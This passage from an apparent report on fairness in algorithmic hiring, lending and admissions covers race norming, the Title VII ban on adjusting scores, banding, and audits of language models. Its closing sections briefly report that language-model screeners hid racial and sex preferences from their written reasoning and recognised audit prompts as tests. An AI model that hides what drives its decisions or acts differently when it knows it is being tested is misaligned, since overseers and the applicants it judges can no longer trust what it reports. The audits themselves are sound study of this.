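Uncrossing a pair of matches therefore never raises the total cost. Repeating this step matches the lowest scorer in S with the lowest in T, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Other matchings sometimes have the same total cost, but if the cost is the squared distance and no two people in a group have the same score, only matching by rank minimizes the total. When the groups differ in size, percentiles replace ranks.

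Each member of S then gets the same treatment as the person at the same percentile of T. If S and T are racial groups, an employer that does this scores people by their rank within their own racial group, which is race norming.

Dwork and colleagues' full procedure may spread one person's match over several members of T, because it also requires similar members of S to have similar matches. A metric built from many attributes may not put people in a single order. But with one test score and without the extra requirement, the mapping that minimizes the total distance between matched people pairs them by percentile within their own group.

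Matching by percentile follows what Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity. They contrast it with absolute similarity, under which two people with the same score are alike, whatever their groups. When the groups' scores differ, an employer that ranks people by score has to choose between the two definitions.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

In the 1980s the US Labor Department chose relative similarity on a national scale. State employment offices used its General Aptitude Test Battery, a 12-part test of cognitive, perceptual and manual skills, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. According to *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent 2020), the department had evidence that the test could help select workers for all 12,000 jobs in the US economy. But it realized that referring people by raw score would exclude many minority applicants and probably create unlawful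 disparate impact.

In 1981 the department gave the states a new scoring method. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter from a 1989 National Academies expert committee report, describes the steps. An office turned each person's raw results into scores for five families of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other") and referred people in order of percentile. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile score of 70. In Bent's example, a raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd.

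Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. Applicants could be misled too. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article in the magazine *Reason*, describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. A handout told him that a score of 50 would mean he had done better than 49 percent of test-takers nationwide, but the office compared him only with his own group. The committee also called this practice deceptive.

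William Bradford Reynolds, who headed the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, considered race norming intentional racial discrimination. The committee had to advise on whether to keep the method, and its analysis is still one of the most careful defenses of it. The committee first considered what makes a test fair, using a study of 136 carpenters whose supervisors had rated their work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
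|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first row suggests the test was unfair to Black carpenters, because it would have screened out half of the good ones. The second suggests it was unfair to white carpenters, because passing was a better sign of good work for them than for Black carpenters. Both can be true when a test predicts imperfectly and the groups' average scores differ. The committee stressed that the errors in the first row fall on low scorers of every race, but a group with a lower average has more low scorers. It concluded that a weak test should not burden groups already harmed by discrimination more heavily than others.

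The test predicted job performance only weakly. Its correlation with supervisors' ratings was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, someone at the 16th percentile on the test still has a 38 percent chance of being an above-average worker. If an office referred 20 percent of majority applicants, ranking by raw score would refer only about 4 percent of minority applicants, while race norming, which ranks by within-group percentile, would refer 20 percent. Because the test was weak, this switch would lose little accuracy. The committee estimated that the correlation between ranking and performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 on less favorable assumptions. The loss would matter more to an employer with 10 or 20 good candidates for each opening than to one choosing one in three.

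The committee also considered a smaller adjustment that depends on how well the test works. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the test's correlation with performance, this method adds

(1 − r²) × m

to each minority applicant's score. With r = 0.3, it closes 91 percent of the gap. With r = 0.7 it would close 51 percent, and with a perfect test it would add nothing. Matching by rank closes the whole gap however good the test is. The committee thought the smaller adjustment might be easier to defend in court, and it does have a reason for its size that parity lacks.

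Another proposal was to refer everyone who qualified under either ranking. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings asks to see four of ten applicants. The raw ranking gives three white applicants and one Black applicant, and the within-group ranking gives one white and three Black. Combining the lists gives six people, three from each group. No one loses a referral, which the committee hoped might satisfy the Justice Department. But the employer still has only two openings, so it has to make the choice that the employment office avoided.

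To measure relative similarity, someone must also choose the group to rank people against. The Labor Department had used national samples of employed people, whose scores could differ from those of applicants for a particular job. When the committee applied the method to workers in 72 jobs, with the cutoff set to accept half of the nonminority workers, the method accepted 55 percent of minority workers in the median job. The committee recommended building better comparison groups and continuing to adjust scores.

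Congress did the opposite and outlawed the adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. By then about 30 state agencies were using the test on some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. After a public outcry, the department had already suspended the adjustments.

### The 1991 ban and learned models

Under section 703(l) of Title VII, an employer or agency choosing or referring people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores, use different cutoff scores or "otherwise alter the results of" an "employment related test" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The section does not cover lenders or colleges, which have to follow other rules.

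Courts have applied the ban to several simple adjustments. In 2001 a federal appeals court said that Chicago would violate it by adding ten points to every Black firefighter's exam score, or by changing scores to give each racial group the same average. In 2006 another appeals court ruled that Shreveport, Louisiana, had used different cutoffs by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex. That court also held that an affirmative action plan must obey section 703(l) even if it would otherwise be valid under *Weber* and *Johnson*.

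Physical tests are an exception in practice, although the section names sex alongside race. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women. It reasoned that men and women differ physiologically and that the two standards were equally demanding. These standards use relative similarity because they compare each candidate's fitness with that of others of the same sex.

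Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field exercise. The city finds that the written exam predicts success well for white candidates and the field exercise predicts it well for nonwhite candidates. Weighting the two parts differently for each group would violate section 703(l), however good the city's evidence. Bent asks whether a machine learning model that learned from the city's data to weigh candidates' records differently by race would also count as an "employment related test".

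Bent thinks the section would not apply. Congress wrote "tests" here, while other parts of Title VII regulate every "employment practice", and the Americans with Disabilities Act separately lists tests and "other selection criteria". The 1991 debates concerned ability tests like the Labor Department's. Bent also argues that an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because grades are not a test. On this reasoning, a model that predicts performance from a person's record would not be a test either.

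This reading of the text is reasonable, but it leaves much unsettled. Congress did not define the term. A model that reads résumés resembles a manager going through files, but a model that scores online puzzles or recorded interviews does the work of an aptitude test, and a judge could easily call it one. If the model's inputs include an exam score that it weighs differently by race, the city is using the arrangement Bent says is illegal. The legislative history also supports him less than he suggests. Legislators in 1991 did not discuss learned models because hardly any employer had one, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have allowed them. Even if Bent is right that section 703(l) does not apply, the model could still violate other parts of Title VII.

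### Score banding

Some employers have tried to make rankings less strict without changing anyone's score. They use banding, which treats all scores within a certain range as equal because small differences may be due to chance.

A common way to set the range of scores that count as similar starts with the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much one person's score would vary across equivalent tests. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), where reliability measures how consistent the test is. The standard error of the difference between two people's scores is √2 times as large, and the range is usually 1.96 times that. Two equally able people would score further apart than this only about 5 percent of the time.

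If a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91, its standard error is 3, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 4.2, and the band is about 8.3 points wide. If the top score is 95, everyone who scored at least 87 is in the top band. The employer then chooses among them by experience, by lottery or, in some plans, partly by race.

In Dwork and colleagues' terms, banding replaces the metric with a coarser one that puts everyone in a band at distance 0, as in their loan example. Like any cutoff, a band also treats people with nearly identical scores differently. If the lowest score in the band is 87, candidates with 87 and 95 count as equal, but a candidate with 86 falls outside it even though the test can't reliably distinguish 86 from 87. Some employers use a sliding band, which moves down as they hire the top scorers, but it always has an edge.

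Courts have generally accepted banding itself. In the 2001 Chicago case, the appeals court treated it as an ordinary way to remove meaningless distinctions between scores, but said that banding adopted to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be race norming. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), another appeals court let San Francisco band its police promotion scores and consider race among other factors within a band. That plan was part of a court-supervised settlement of a discrimination case. Choosing by race within a band is a racial preference, and a city without such a history would have a hard time meeting strict scrutiny if it copied San Francisco's plan today.

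An employer can avoid this problem by drawing lots within the band, but this may have little effect on group shares. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 80 in T and 70 in S. About 24 percent of T and 4 percent of S would score 87 or more. Banding ignores differences of only a few points, and the averages of these groups differ by 10.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

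Relative similarity is easiest to justify if scores understate what members of S can do. Dwork and colleagues defend an adjusted metric on this ground, since unequal access to resources may keep people from developing their potential. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out the assumptions behind this argument and its opposite.

"On the (im)possibility of fairness" distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the measurements the decision-maker has (the observed space). For example, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a survey score for it. One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", which formally means that measurement changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount ε. The other is "we're all equal", which means that the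 groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any large gap in scores comes from the measurement or from what happened before it.

Friedler and colleagues show that a decision-maker can guarantee similar treatment for people who are truly similar only by assuming that the scores are accurate, an assumption that suits absolute similarity. Methods meant to prevent discrimination between groups need the assumption that the groups are equal, which suits relative similarity.

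Usually nobody can test either assumption directly. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend at the same rate, although police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Arrest records would then show a false difference in reoffending. A developer who has only arrest records cannot tell this case from one in which the rates really differ.

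Even if the groups are equal, matching by rank also requires that measurement keep people in the right order within each group. Suppose bad schools took 10 points off the score of everyone in S. Ranking people within S would correct for that exactly. But if only half of S went to bad schools, the other half would rank too high within the group. Ranking within groups would also do nothing for members of T who went to the same bad schools. A metric that adjusted for the school would be more accurate and would not need anyone's race.

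The Labor Department's test shows that adjusting scores can be defended without assuming that the groups perform equally well on the job. In the carpenters' study, supervisors rated 78 percent of the white workers and 36 percent of the Black workers as good. The National Academies committee found that a single prediction formula, if anything, slightly overestimated Black workers' performance. Unless the supervisors were biased, which the committee thought possible, the scores did not understate how well Black applicants would currently do the job. The committee still defended the adjustment because the test made many mistakes. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline on hiring tests, describes a related argument. If Black and white averages differ by one standard deviation on aptitude tests but only 0.3 to 0.4 on job performance, hiring by test score exaggerates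 the difference that matters to the employer.

A claim of undeveloped potential is separate because it concerns what people could do after more training. Supervisors' ratings of current workers are poor evidence for or against it. The claim is more persuasive for a college or an apprenticeship, which exists to develop ability, than for a job that requires the skill on the first day.

Under the Labor Department's method, a white applicant with a raw score of 300 could rank far below a Black applicant with the same score, and could object to being passed over. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the white applicant has no complaint unless they reject the assumption that the groups are equal. By this argument, if the assumption is true, the same score is evidence of greater ability in someone who faced more obstacles.

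That answer works better for groups than for individuals. The white applicant can agree that the two groups are equally able on average and still doubt that this particular rival, who may have gone to the same school, is better than the score suggests. The complaint carries weight in US law because Title VII protects individuals and *SFFA* forbids universities to make assumptions about applicants based on race alone. It also has wide appeal, since the National Academies report observed that many people who had supported equal competition came to oppose preferential treatment on the same principles.

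### Fixed weights and unrecorded judgment

A published metric has the advantage of showing applicants how an institution compares them. Under the admissions cases, this openness was a legal disadvantage for 20 years, because *Gratz* rejected fixed points for race and *Grutter* accepted flexible judgment.

*The Goose and the Gander*, a law review comment on *SFFA*, considers what an admissions director could do under those two decisions. The director could not fix the weight of race in advance. The director also seemed to be barred from using race as a consistent tiebreaker between otherwise identical applicants, and perhaps from ever letting race decide a case. But a preference that never decides a case has no effect. The comment concludes that the real difference between Michigan's law school and its undergraduate college was that the law school left no record of when race had mattered.

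Harvard and the University of North Carolina worked the same way. Harvard agreed that race was decisive for part of its class, but it gave race no set weight and did not record when it decided an outcome. Justice Sonia Sotomayor could point out in her *SFFA* dissent that years of litigation had not produced a single example of an applicant admitted because of "race alone".

On a less cynical reading of *Grutter*, a person who reads a whole file may see that race shaped one applicant's life far more than another's, which a flat bonus cannot reflect. An algorithm could also vary the weight it gives race, but only by following a rule that its developer wrote or that it learned from data. If race is one of the inputs, an auditor with access to the model can change the race in each applicant's record and run the model again. The results that change show where race was decisive, even when nobody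 can easily explain a learned model. Dwork and colleagues add that an outsider with a suitable metric could check a system for unfair treatment even if the system lacks the data the metric uses.

*SFFA* removed most of the legal advantage of vagueness in admissions. A university that weighs race for the sake of diversity now breaks the law whether it uses points or judgment. The remaining difference is how easily someone can prove the violation. The comment predicts that universities will be able to keep giving racial preferences if they stop acknowledging them, because in *Washington v. Davis* and *McCleskey v. Kemp* the Supreme Court held that statistics could not establish a constitutional discrimination claim without proof of intent.

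That prediction looks overconfident in late 2026. The Justice Department relied heavily on admissions statistics in its findings against the law schools at Berkeley and UCLA, though no court has ruled on those findings. Internal emails and testimony can also reveal intent. A university that hid its preferences would be concealing a violation, and a developer who wants a lawful system could not use its success as a guide. But an institution remedying specific discrimination helps its case by stating the numbers.

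Employment law still favors unquantified judgment in one respect. Under a valid plan, a manager may be able to consider sex case by case even where the employer could not include it in a scoring formula. In *Johnson*, the county agency could promote a woman whose interview score was two points below a man's. If that interview counts as an "employment related test", section 703(l) would now forbid the agency to add three points to every woman's score, although the same woman would get the job.

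## What a model gains from using group membership

Deleting race and sex from a model's data, as many developers do to make it fair, often doesn't remove the information, because the model can recover it from other variables. Where the model can't recover it, its predictions may be less accurate for one group than they would have been with it. These are the main technical reasons for letting a model use group membership, whether or not the law allows it.

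### What deletion leaves behind

Dwork and colleagues list discrimination through "redundant encodings", variables that reveal group membership indirectly, among the evils a fairness rule should prevent. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the extreme case. If a formula g gives a person's group z from the remaining data x, a developer can replace any rule f(x, z) with f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking the group as an input.

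Other information about a person often reveals their group membership partially but rarely perfectly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen anonymous résumés, adding to each a line about membership in a college's alumni network. The models' decisions differed depending on whether the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the models' internal representation of race, so race was probably part of the cause. Research summarized in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that nine other language models picked up demographic identity from the prose of de-identified résumés.

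Deleting group membership also hides disparities, because a lender cannot compare approval rates for S and T without knowing who belongs to which group. The lender can avoid this problem by keeping group membership in a separate file and using it only to check the model's results.

A separate file does not help when the same record means different things in different groups. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, S and T, and 200 in each group have a family history of a certain cancer. The cancer develops in 10 percent of people with a family history and 2 percent of people without one. The clinic has recorded every family history in T but only 50 of the 200 in S.

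| Group | Family history on record | No family history on record |
|---|---|---|
| T | 200 people, 20 cancers (10%) | 800 people, 16 cancers (2%) |
| S | 50 people, 5 cancers (10%) | 950 people, 31 cancers (3.3%) |
| Both | 250 people, 25 cancers (10%) | 1,750 people, 47 cancers (2.7%) |

A model that doesn't use group membership predicts a risk of 2.7 percent for everyone without a recorded history, which is too low for S and too high for T. If the clinic screens people with a predicted risk of at least 3 percent, it will miss 31 of the 36 cancers in S. With a model that uses group membership, the clinic would screen everyone in S, which finds the other 31 cancers but requires 950 more screenings.

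*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found a similar pattern among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than white participants, but they reported less family history of it and were more likely not to know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent for white participants and not at all for Black participants. A model without race estimated a 26 percent increase for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Adding race raised the Black share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent, in a sample that was 69.1 percent Black. The model ranked patients only slightly better with race included, so the main benefit was more accurate risk estimates for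 each group.

Using race can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. The correction made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. Zink and colleagues estimated their adjustment from patients' later cancers instead of assuming it. They warn that adding race may not help if the outcome a model learns to predict is biased, which is a concern for the many hiring and admissions models that learn from past human decisions.

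### Separate cutoffs and the cost of parity

Group membership also makes parity cheaper. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and S ends up with a lower approval rate than T. To close the gap, the lender has to approve some people in S whom it would have refused, or refuse some people in T whom it would have approved. Changing the decision for someone whose chance of repaying is p costs, in expected correct decisions,

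|2p − 1|.

Approving a person with a 48 percent chance adds 0.04 expected errors, while approving a person with a 30 percent chance adds 0.4. Within each group, changing the decisions for the people closest to 50 percent therefore adds the fewest expected errors. Changing decisions in that order amounts to lowering the cutoff for S, raising it for T, or both.

Lipton and colleagues prove that group-specific cutoffs give the highest accuracy of any rule that satisfies parity. The same holds for looser requirements that only limit the difference or the ratio between the groups' rates. The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying, which no real lender does. Like race norming, separate cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group, so nobody loses a loan to a less creditworthy member of the same group.

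Some developers want equal selection rates across groups from a model that does not use group membership when it makes a decision. They use group membership only in training, for example to penalize models that produce unequal rates. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. In hiring, a model trained this way can raise the selection rate for women only by favoring features that women tend to have, whether or not those features matter for the job.

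Lipton and colleagues showed the effect with 2,000 invented job candidates. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women generally had longer hair. Past hiring had depended on experience alone. A published method of this type brought the hiring rates for men and women close together, partly by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the company would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with much less experience.

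A test on real applications from about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university produced a milder version of the same problem. The program had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4 percent of the men's rate. Using sex in training raised this to 77.6 percent, the most the method could achieve. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose records resembled men's.

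The table gives the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means parity. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3 percent, which is hardly better than the other method at the same accuracy. But they could reach full parity with a loss of less than one more percentage point of accuracy, which the other method could not do. Their advantage was larger on most of the five public datasets in the paper.

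| Dataset and attribute | No correction | Attribute used only in training | Separate cutoffs, at the same accuracy as the training-only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default, sex | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee turnover, marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer turnover, marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Some of the training-only method's poor results come from the approximations it uses, so a better method might improve on them. But the theorem shows that, for the same acceptance rates, no rule that ignores group membership can be more accurate than separate cutoffs. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, so if those records reflect discrimination, a less accurate rule may be no worse.

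*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. An admissions model that reaches parity through proxies for gender rewards applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. This correction is meant to help women, but it hurts women who apply in machine learning and gives future applicants a reason to avoid the fields with the smallest share of women.

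### Ranking college applicants without race

After *SFFA*, colleges that had used race in ranking models had to remove it. Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, estimated the effect of this change using 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused US university. They trained models on three years of admissions decisions and tested them on the 15,540 applicants of 2022–23. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each model predicted applicants' chances of admission, and the 20 percent with the highest predictions formed a pool for staff to read first.

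| Group of applicants | Under-represented minorities | Low income | First in family to attend college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top pool, all variables | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Top pool, without race | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Top pool, without race, sex, family background and similar variables | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Leaving out applicants' intended major, by comparison, barely changed the minority share.

The pool chosen without race had a slightly higher average test score, at the 97.8th percentile instead of the 97.0th, a difference of about 10 points on the SAT. The university had admitted or waitlisted 49 percent of this pool, compared with 47 percent of the pool chosen with race. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing race greatly reduced diversity without a meaningful gain in merit. This conclusion is reasonable for this university, but both measures of merit are limited. About a third of applicants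 in the test-optional years sent no scores, and the admission and waitlist decisions came from the policy under study.

The model was trained to imitate admissions officers who had taken race into account, so the results also do not show that race helps to predict academic ability. Under-represented minorities made up 16 percent of applicants but 51 percent of those admitted, and the model reproduced that preference when it was given race. The published shares imply that it put about 65 percent of minority applicants and 11 percent of everyone else in the top pool, compared with about 25 and 19 percent without race. Removing race brought the model much closer to statistical parity, and imposing parity on the model that used race would have sharply reduced the number of minority applicants in the pool.

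Lee and colleagues also measured how much individual results depended on chance. They trained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the data and counted a result as consistent if about 97.5 percent of the versions agreed. With race included, 9 percent of applicants were consistently in the top pool, 60 percent were consistently outside it, and 31 percent could land on either side. Without race, the uncertain share rose to 42 percent and only 5 percent were consistently in the pool. One likely reason is that race had settled the ranking of many applicants, and removing it opened places for many similar candidates. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), found that individual results varied about 70 percent more between policies than between repeated runs of one policy.

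### How admissions preferences affect later hiring

A college that uses group membership in admissions also changes what employers can infer from its degree. In Kannan and colleagues' model, each student has a fixed level of ability, and the entrance exam and college grades both measure it with random error. The employer knows the college's rules and each graduate's group, and hires anyone whose expected ability is high enough.

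Suppose ability averages 60 in T and 50 in S, and the college admits nearly everybody. Suppose also that grades are noisy enough for a rational employer to give equal weight to a graduate's grade and the average ability of the graduate's group. The employer will then estimate the ability of a graduate with a grade of 80 at 70 if the graduate is from T and 65 if the graduate is from S. An employer who wants an ability of at least 70 will accept a grade of 80 from T but require 90 from S.

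A selective college changes this calculation because admission is evidence of ability. The higher the cutoff a group had to pass, the more an employer expects of its graduates. A lower cutoff for S, the usual form of preference, would therefore make the employer demand even higher grades from S. The college in this example would have to set a *higher* cutoff for S to get the employer to require the same grade from both groups.

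Kannan and colleagues prove that a college can always find suitable cutoffs if it faces a single employer whose standard it knows. If employers' standards vary over a range, no pair of cutoffs makes group membership irrelevant to all of them. In that case, the college also cannot give equally able students from S and T the same chance of being both admitted and hired, unless it admits nobody. It can achieve both goals by withholding grades, as several top business schools do, and setting one cutoff for everyone, high enough that employers hire every graduate.

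The model leaves out any gain in ability from college, any bias in either group's exam scores or grades, and any value employers place on diversity. If the exam understated ability in S, employers would have reason to think more highly of graduates from S, because they had been admitted despite that bias.

Evidence from Brazil suggests an effect that the model does not predict. *The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-scale Affirmative Action* (2023) found that the top students at an elite university later earned less if their majors had been more exposed to affirmative action. The difference lasted at least ten years after they applied, although their graduation rates had not changed. In Kannan and colleagues' model, a preference for S gives an employer no reason to think less of graduates from T, because the employer knows who belongs to which group. Employers who don't know, and who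 judge a degree by its average holder, might think less of them. Changes in classmates and professional contacts could also explain the lower earnings.

### Language models and "difference awareness"

Lipton and colleagues' experiments used models trained on a table of data to make one decision. Employers can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model, whose input has no race column to include or delete. Researchers have therefore asked when such a model should treat groups differently, and whether it already does.

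Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests wrongly reward models for treating all groups the same. A model that never distinguished between groups could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier benchmarks for language models. The researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction. In the set on affirmative action, one question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts who are Black, who are white, or neither. The expected answer is Black Americans, because they are under-represented in that occupation.

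Wang and colleagues scored ten models on how often they drew a distinction between groups when they should have, and on how often the distinctions they drew were justified. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. More capable models were better at avoiding unjustified distinctions but no better at drawing justified ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models perform worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

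In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. When they had a model decide whether a distinction was justified before answering, it drew more of the expected distinctions. This method scored best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

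However, that score counts only the questions that call for a distinction, so a model can improve it by drawing distinctions everywhere. This is largely what happened with affirmative action. Half of the affirmative action questions call for no extra effort for either group, yet in the first step eight of the ten models decided more than 96 percent of the time that a distinction was justified. The two-step prompt replaced a habit of not drawing distinctions with a habit of drawing them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it moves the shortcut to an earlier step.

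The affirmative action questions are also a weak test of judgment because they leave out the cause of under-representation and do not specify whether "effort" means outreach or preference.

### Preferences that nobody chose

People first worried that language models used in hiring would copy human discrimination against minorities and women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found such bias in the oldest of the 14 models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023. They matched 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, to real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo recommended interviews for white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favored women.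 One model from 2023 cannot represent its generation, but the results for later models are much better supported because they come from 13 models.

Other audits also found that models favored women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were 14.46 percent more likely overall to hire women than otherwise identical men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models scored women higher in a Japanese setting, and the difference was statistically significant in four of five models.

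The preferences depend heavily on context. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in simple tests with instructions not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to interview only the top 10 percent, the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job ad could even reverse the direction of the bias. Inclusive language helped non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

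*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the newest large audit, found much less. It tested five recent models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicants' names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Black applicants' ratings were higher by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, too little to count as a finding. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first helped at least as much as any demographic difference. These results cast doubt on large, general preferences in current models, but they do not rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic details, because the audit's prompts were minimal. The models also identified the more obvious tests as tests nearly every time.

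A preference of this kind differs from both separate cutoffs and fair affirmative action because nobody has decided which group it should help or by how much. An employer could introduce one by rewriting a job ad. Karvonen and Marks removed most of it by changing the models' internal activity. They compared that activity on texts about Black and white people, and about men and women, to find the directions in which race and sex shifted it. They moved each résumé's representation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Making the models blind this way required texts labeled by race and sex.

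## Which uses of group membership the law treats as discrimination

The clinic described earlier had incomplete family histories for patients in S, so it could find 31 more cancers by letting its model use group membership. An engineer would be right to call group membership useful information here, since it corrects an error in the data. But a court, like a lawyer, would start by comparing two patients with the same records, one from S and one from T. The clinic screens only the patient from S, and group membership is the only reason.

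Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race" or sex. Courts therefore look at why the employer treated a particular person as it did, and a rule can be illegal even if it is more accurate on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made female employees pay about 15 percent more into its pension fund than men, because women on average live longer and collect more. Although the statistics were sound, the Supreme Court found a violation because many women do not outlive the average man and the department had charged each woman according to her sex.

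An employer or agency has to justify a race-aware practice only if the practice counts as discrimination. Under Title VII, a worker must show an adverse action taken because of race. Under equal protection, strict scrutiny applies when a government uses a racial classification, as *Race-Aware Algorithms* explains. The Supreme Court has never defined "classification", according to Bent, so it is open to argument whether the term covers models that use race only during development.

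### The legal position at each stage

Courts have said very little about race-aware models, so the positions below rest mostly on cases about exams, recruitment and schools. These positions concern race, and a government has somewhat more freedom to use sex as a criterion.

| Stage | Example | Legal position | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting group data | Asking applicants their race on a separate form | Usually lawful | Largely settled, with limits on lenders |
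| Auditing | Comparing selection rates or errors by race | Lawful | Largely settled |
| Choosing features or labels | Dropping biased supervisor ratings | Probably lawful if one formula scores everyone | Appeals court precedent on exams |
| Choosing among trained models | Taking the equally accurate model with the smallest gap | Probably lawful | Mostly scholarly argument |
| Constraining training | Penalizing gaps in selection rates | Uncertain | Scholars disagree |
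| Using race as an input | Letting race change the weight of other facts | Probably unlawful without a recognized justification | Scholars defend some uses |
| Setting group thresholds | A lower cutoff for S | Unlawful without a recognized justification | Largely settled |

Governments routinely collect racial data. Law professor Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a suit to keep racial questions off the census, which a federal district court rejected because gathering information differs from using a racial classification to treat people differently. But federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race outside mortgage lending, so a lender that wants to audit its model may have to estimate race from names and addresses.

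Auditing also raises few legal problems. In 2007 Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that tracking enrollment and performance by race probably would not require strict scrutiny. He wrote only for himself, but in 2015 he repeated for a majority that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a racial problem.

The best-known audit of an algorithm shows why auditors need data on race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, although race was not an input. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Nobody could have checked either claim without knowing the defendants' race. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the maker's measure concerns what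 a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while ProPublica's concerns how to act on the scores. On this view, unequal error rates suggest that the data or their use may be unfair, but do not prove it.

An audit creates evidence that applicants can use against the employer in court. Rejected minority applicants can use it if the employer ignores a gap the audit finds, and other applicants can use it if the employer closes the gap by adjusting scores.

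A developer who finds a problem may change what the model predicts or which facts it considers. Kim's example is a health care algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their predicted costs made them look healthier. Researchers showed that predicting chronic conditions instead was similarly accurate and substantially reduced the disparity. Kim considers such a change clearly lawful, even if race motivates it, because the new formula does not use anyone's race to decide who gets help. For the same reason, an employer could stop using supervisor ratings that were lower for Black workers than for equally productive colleagues.

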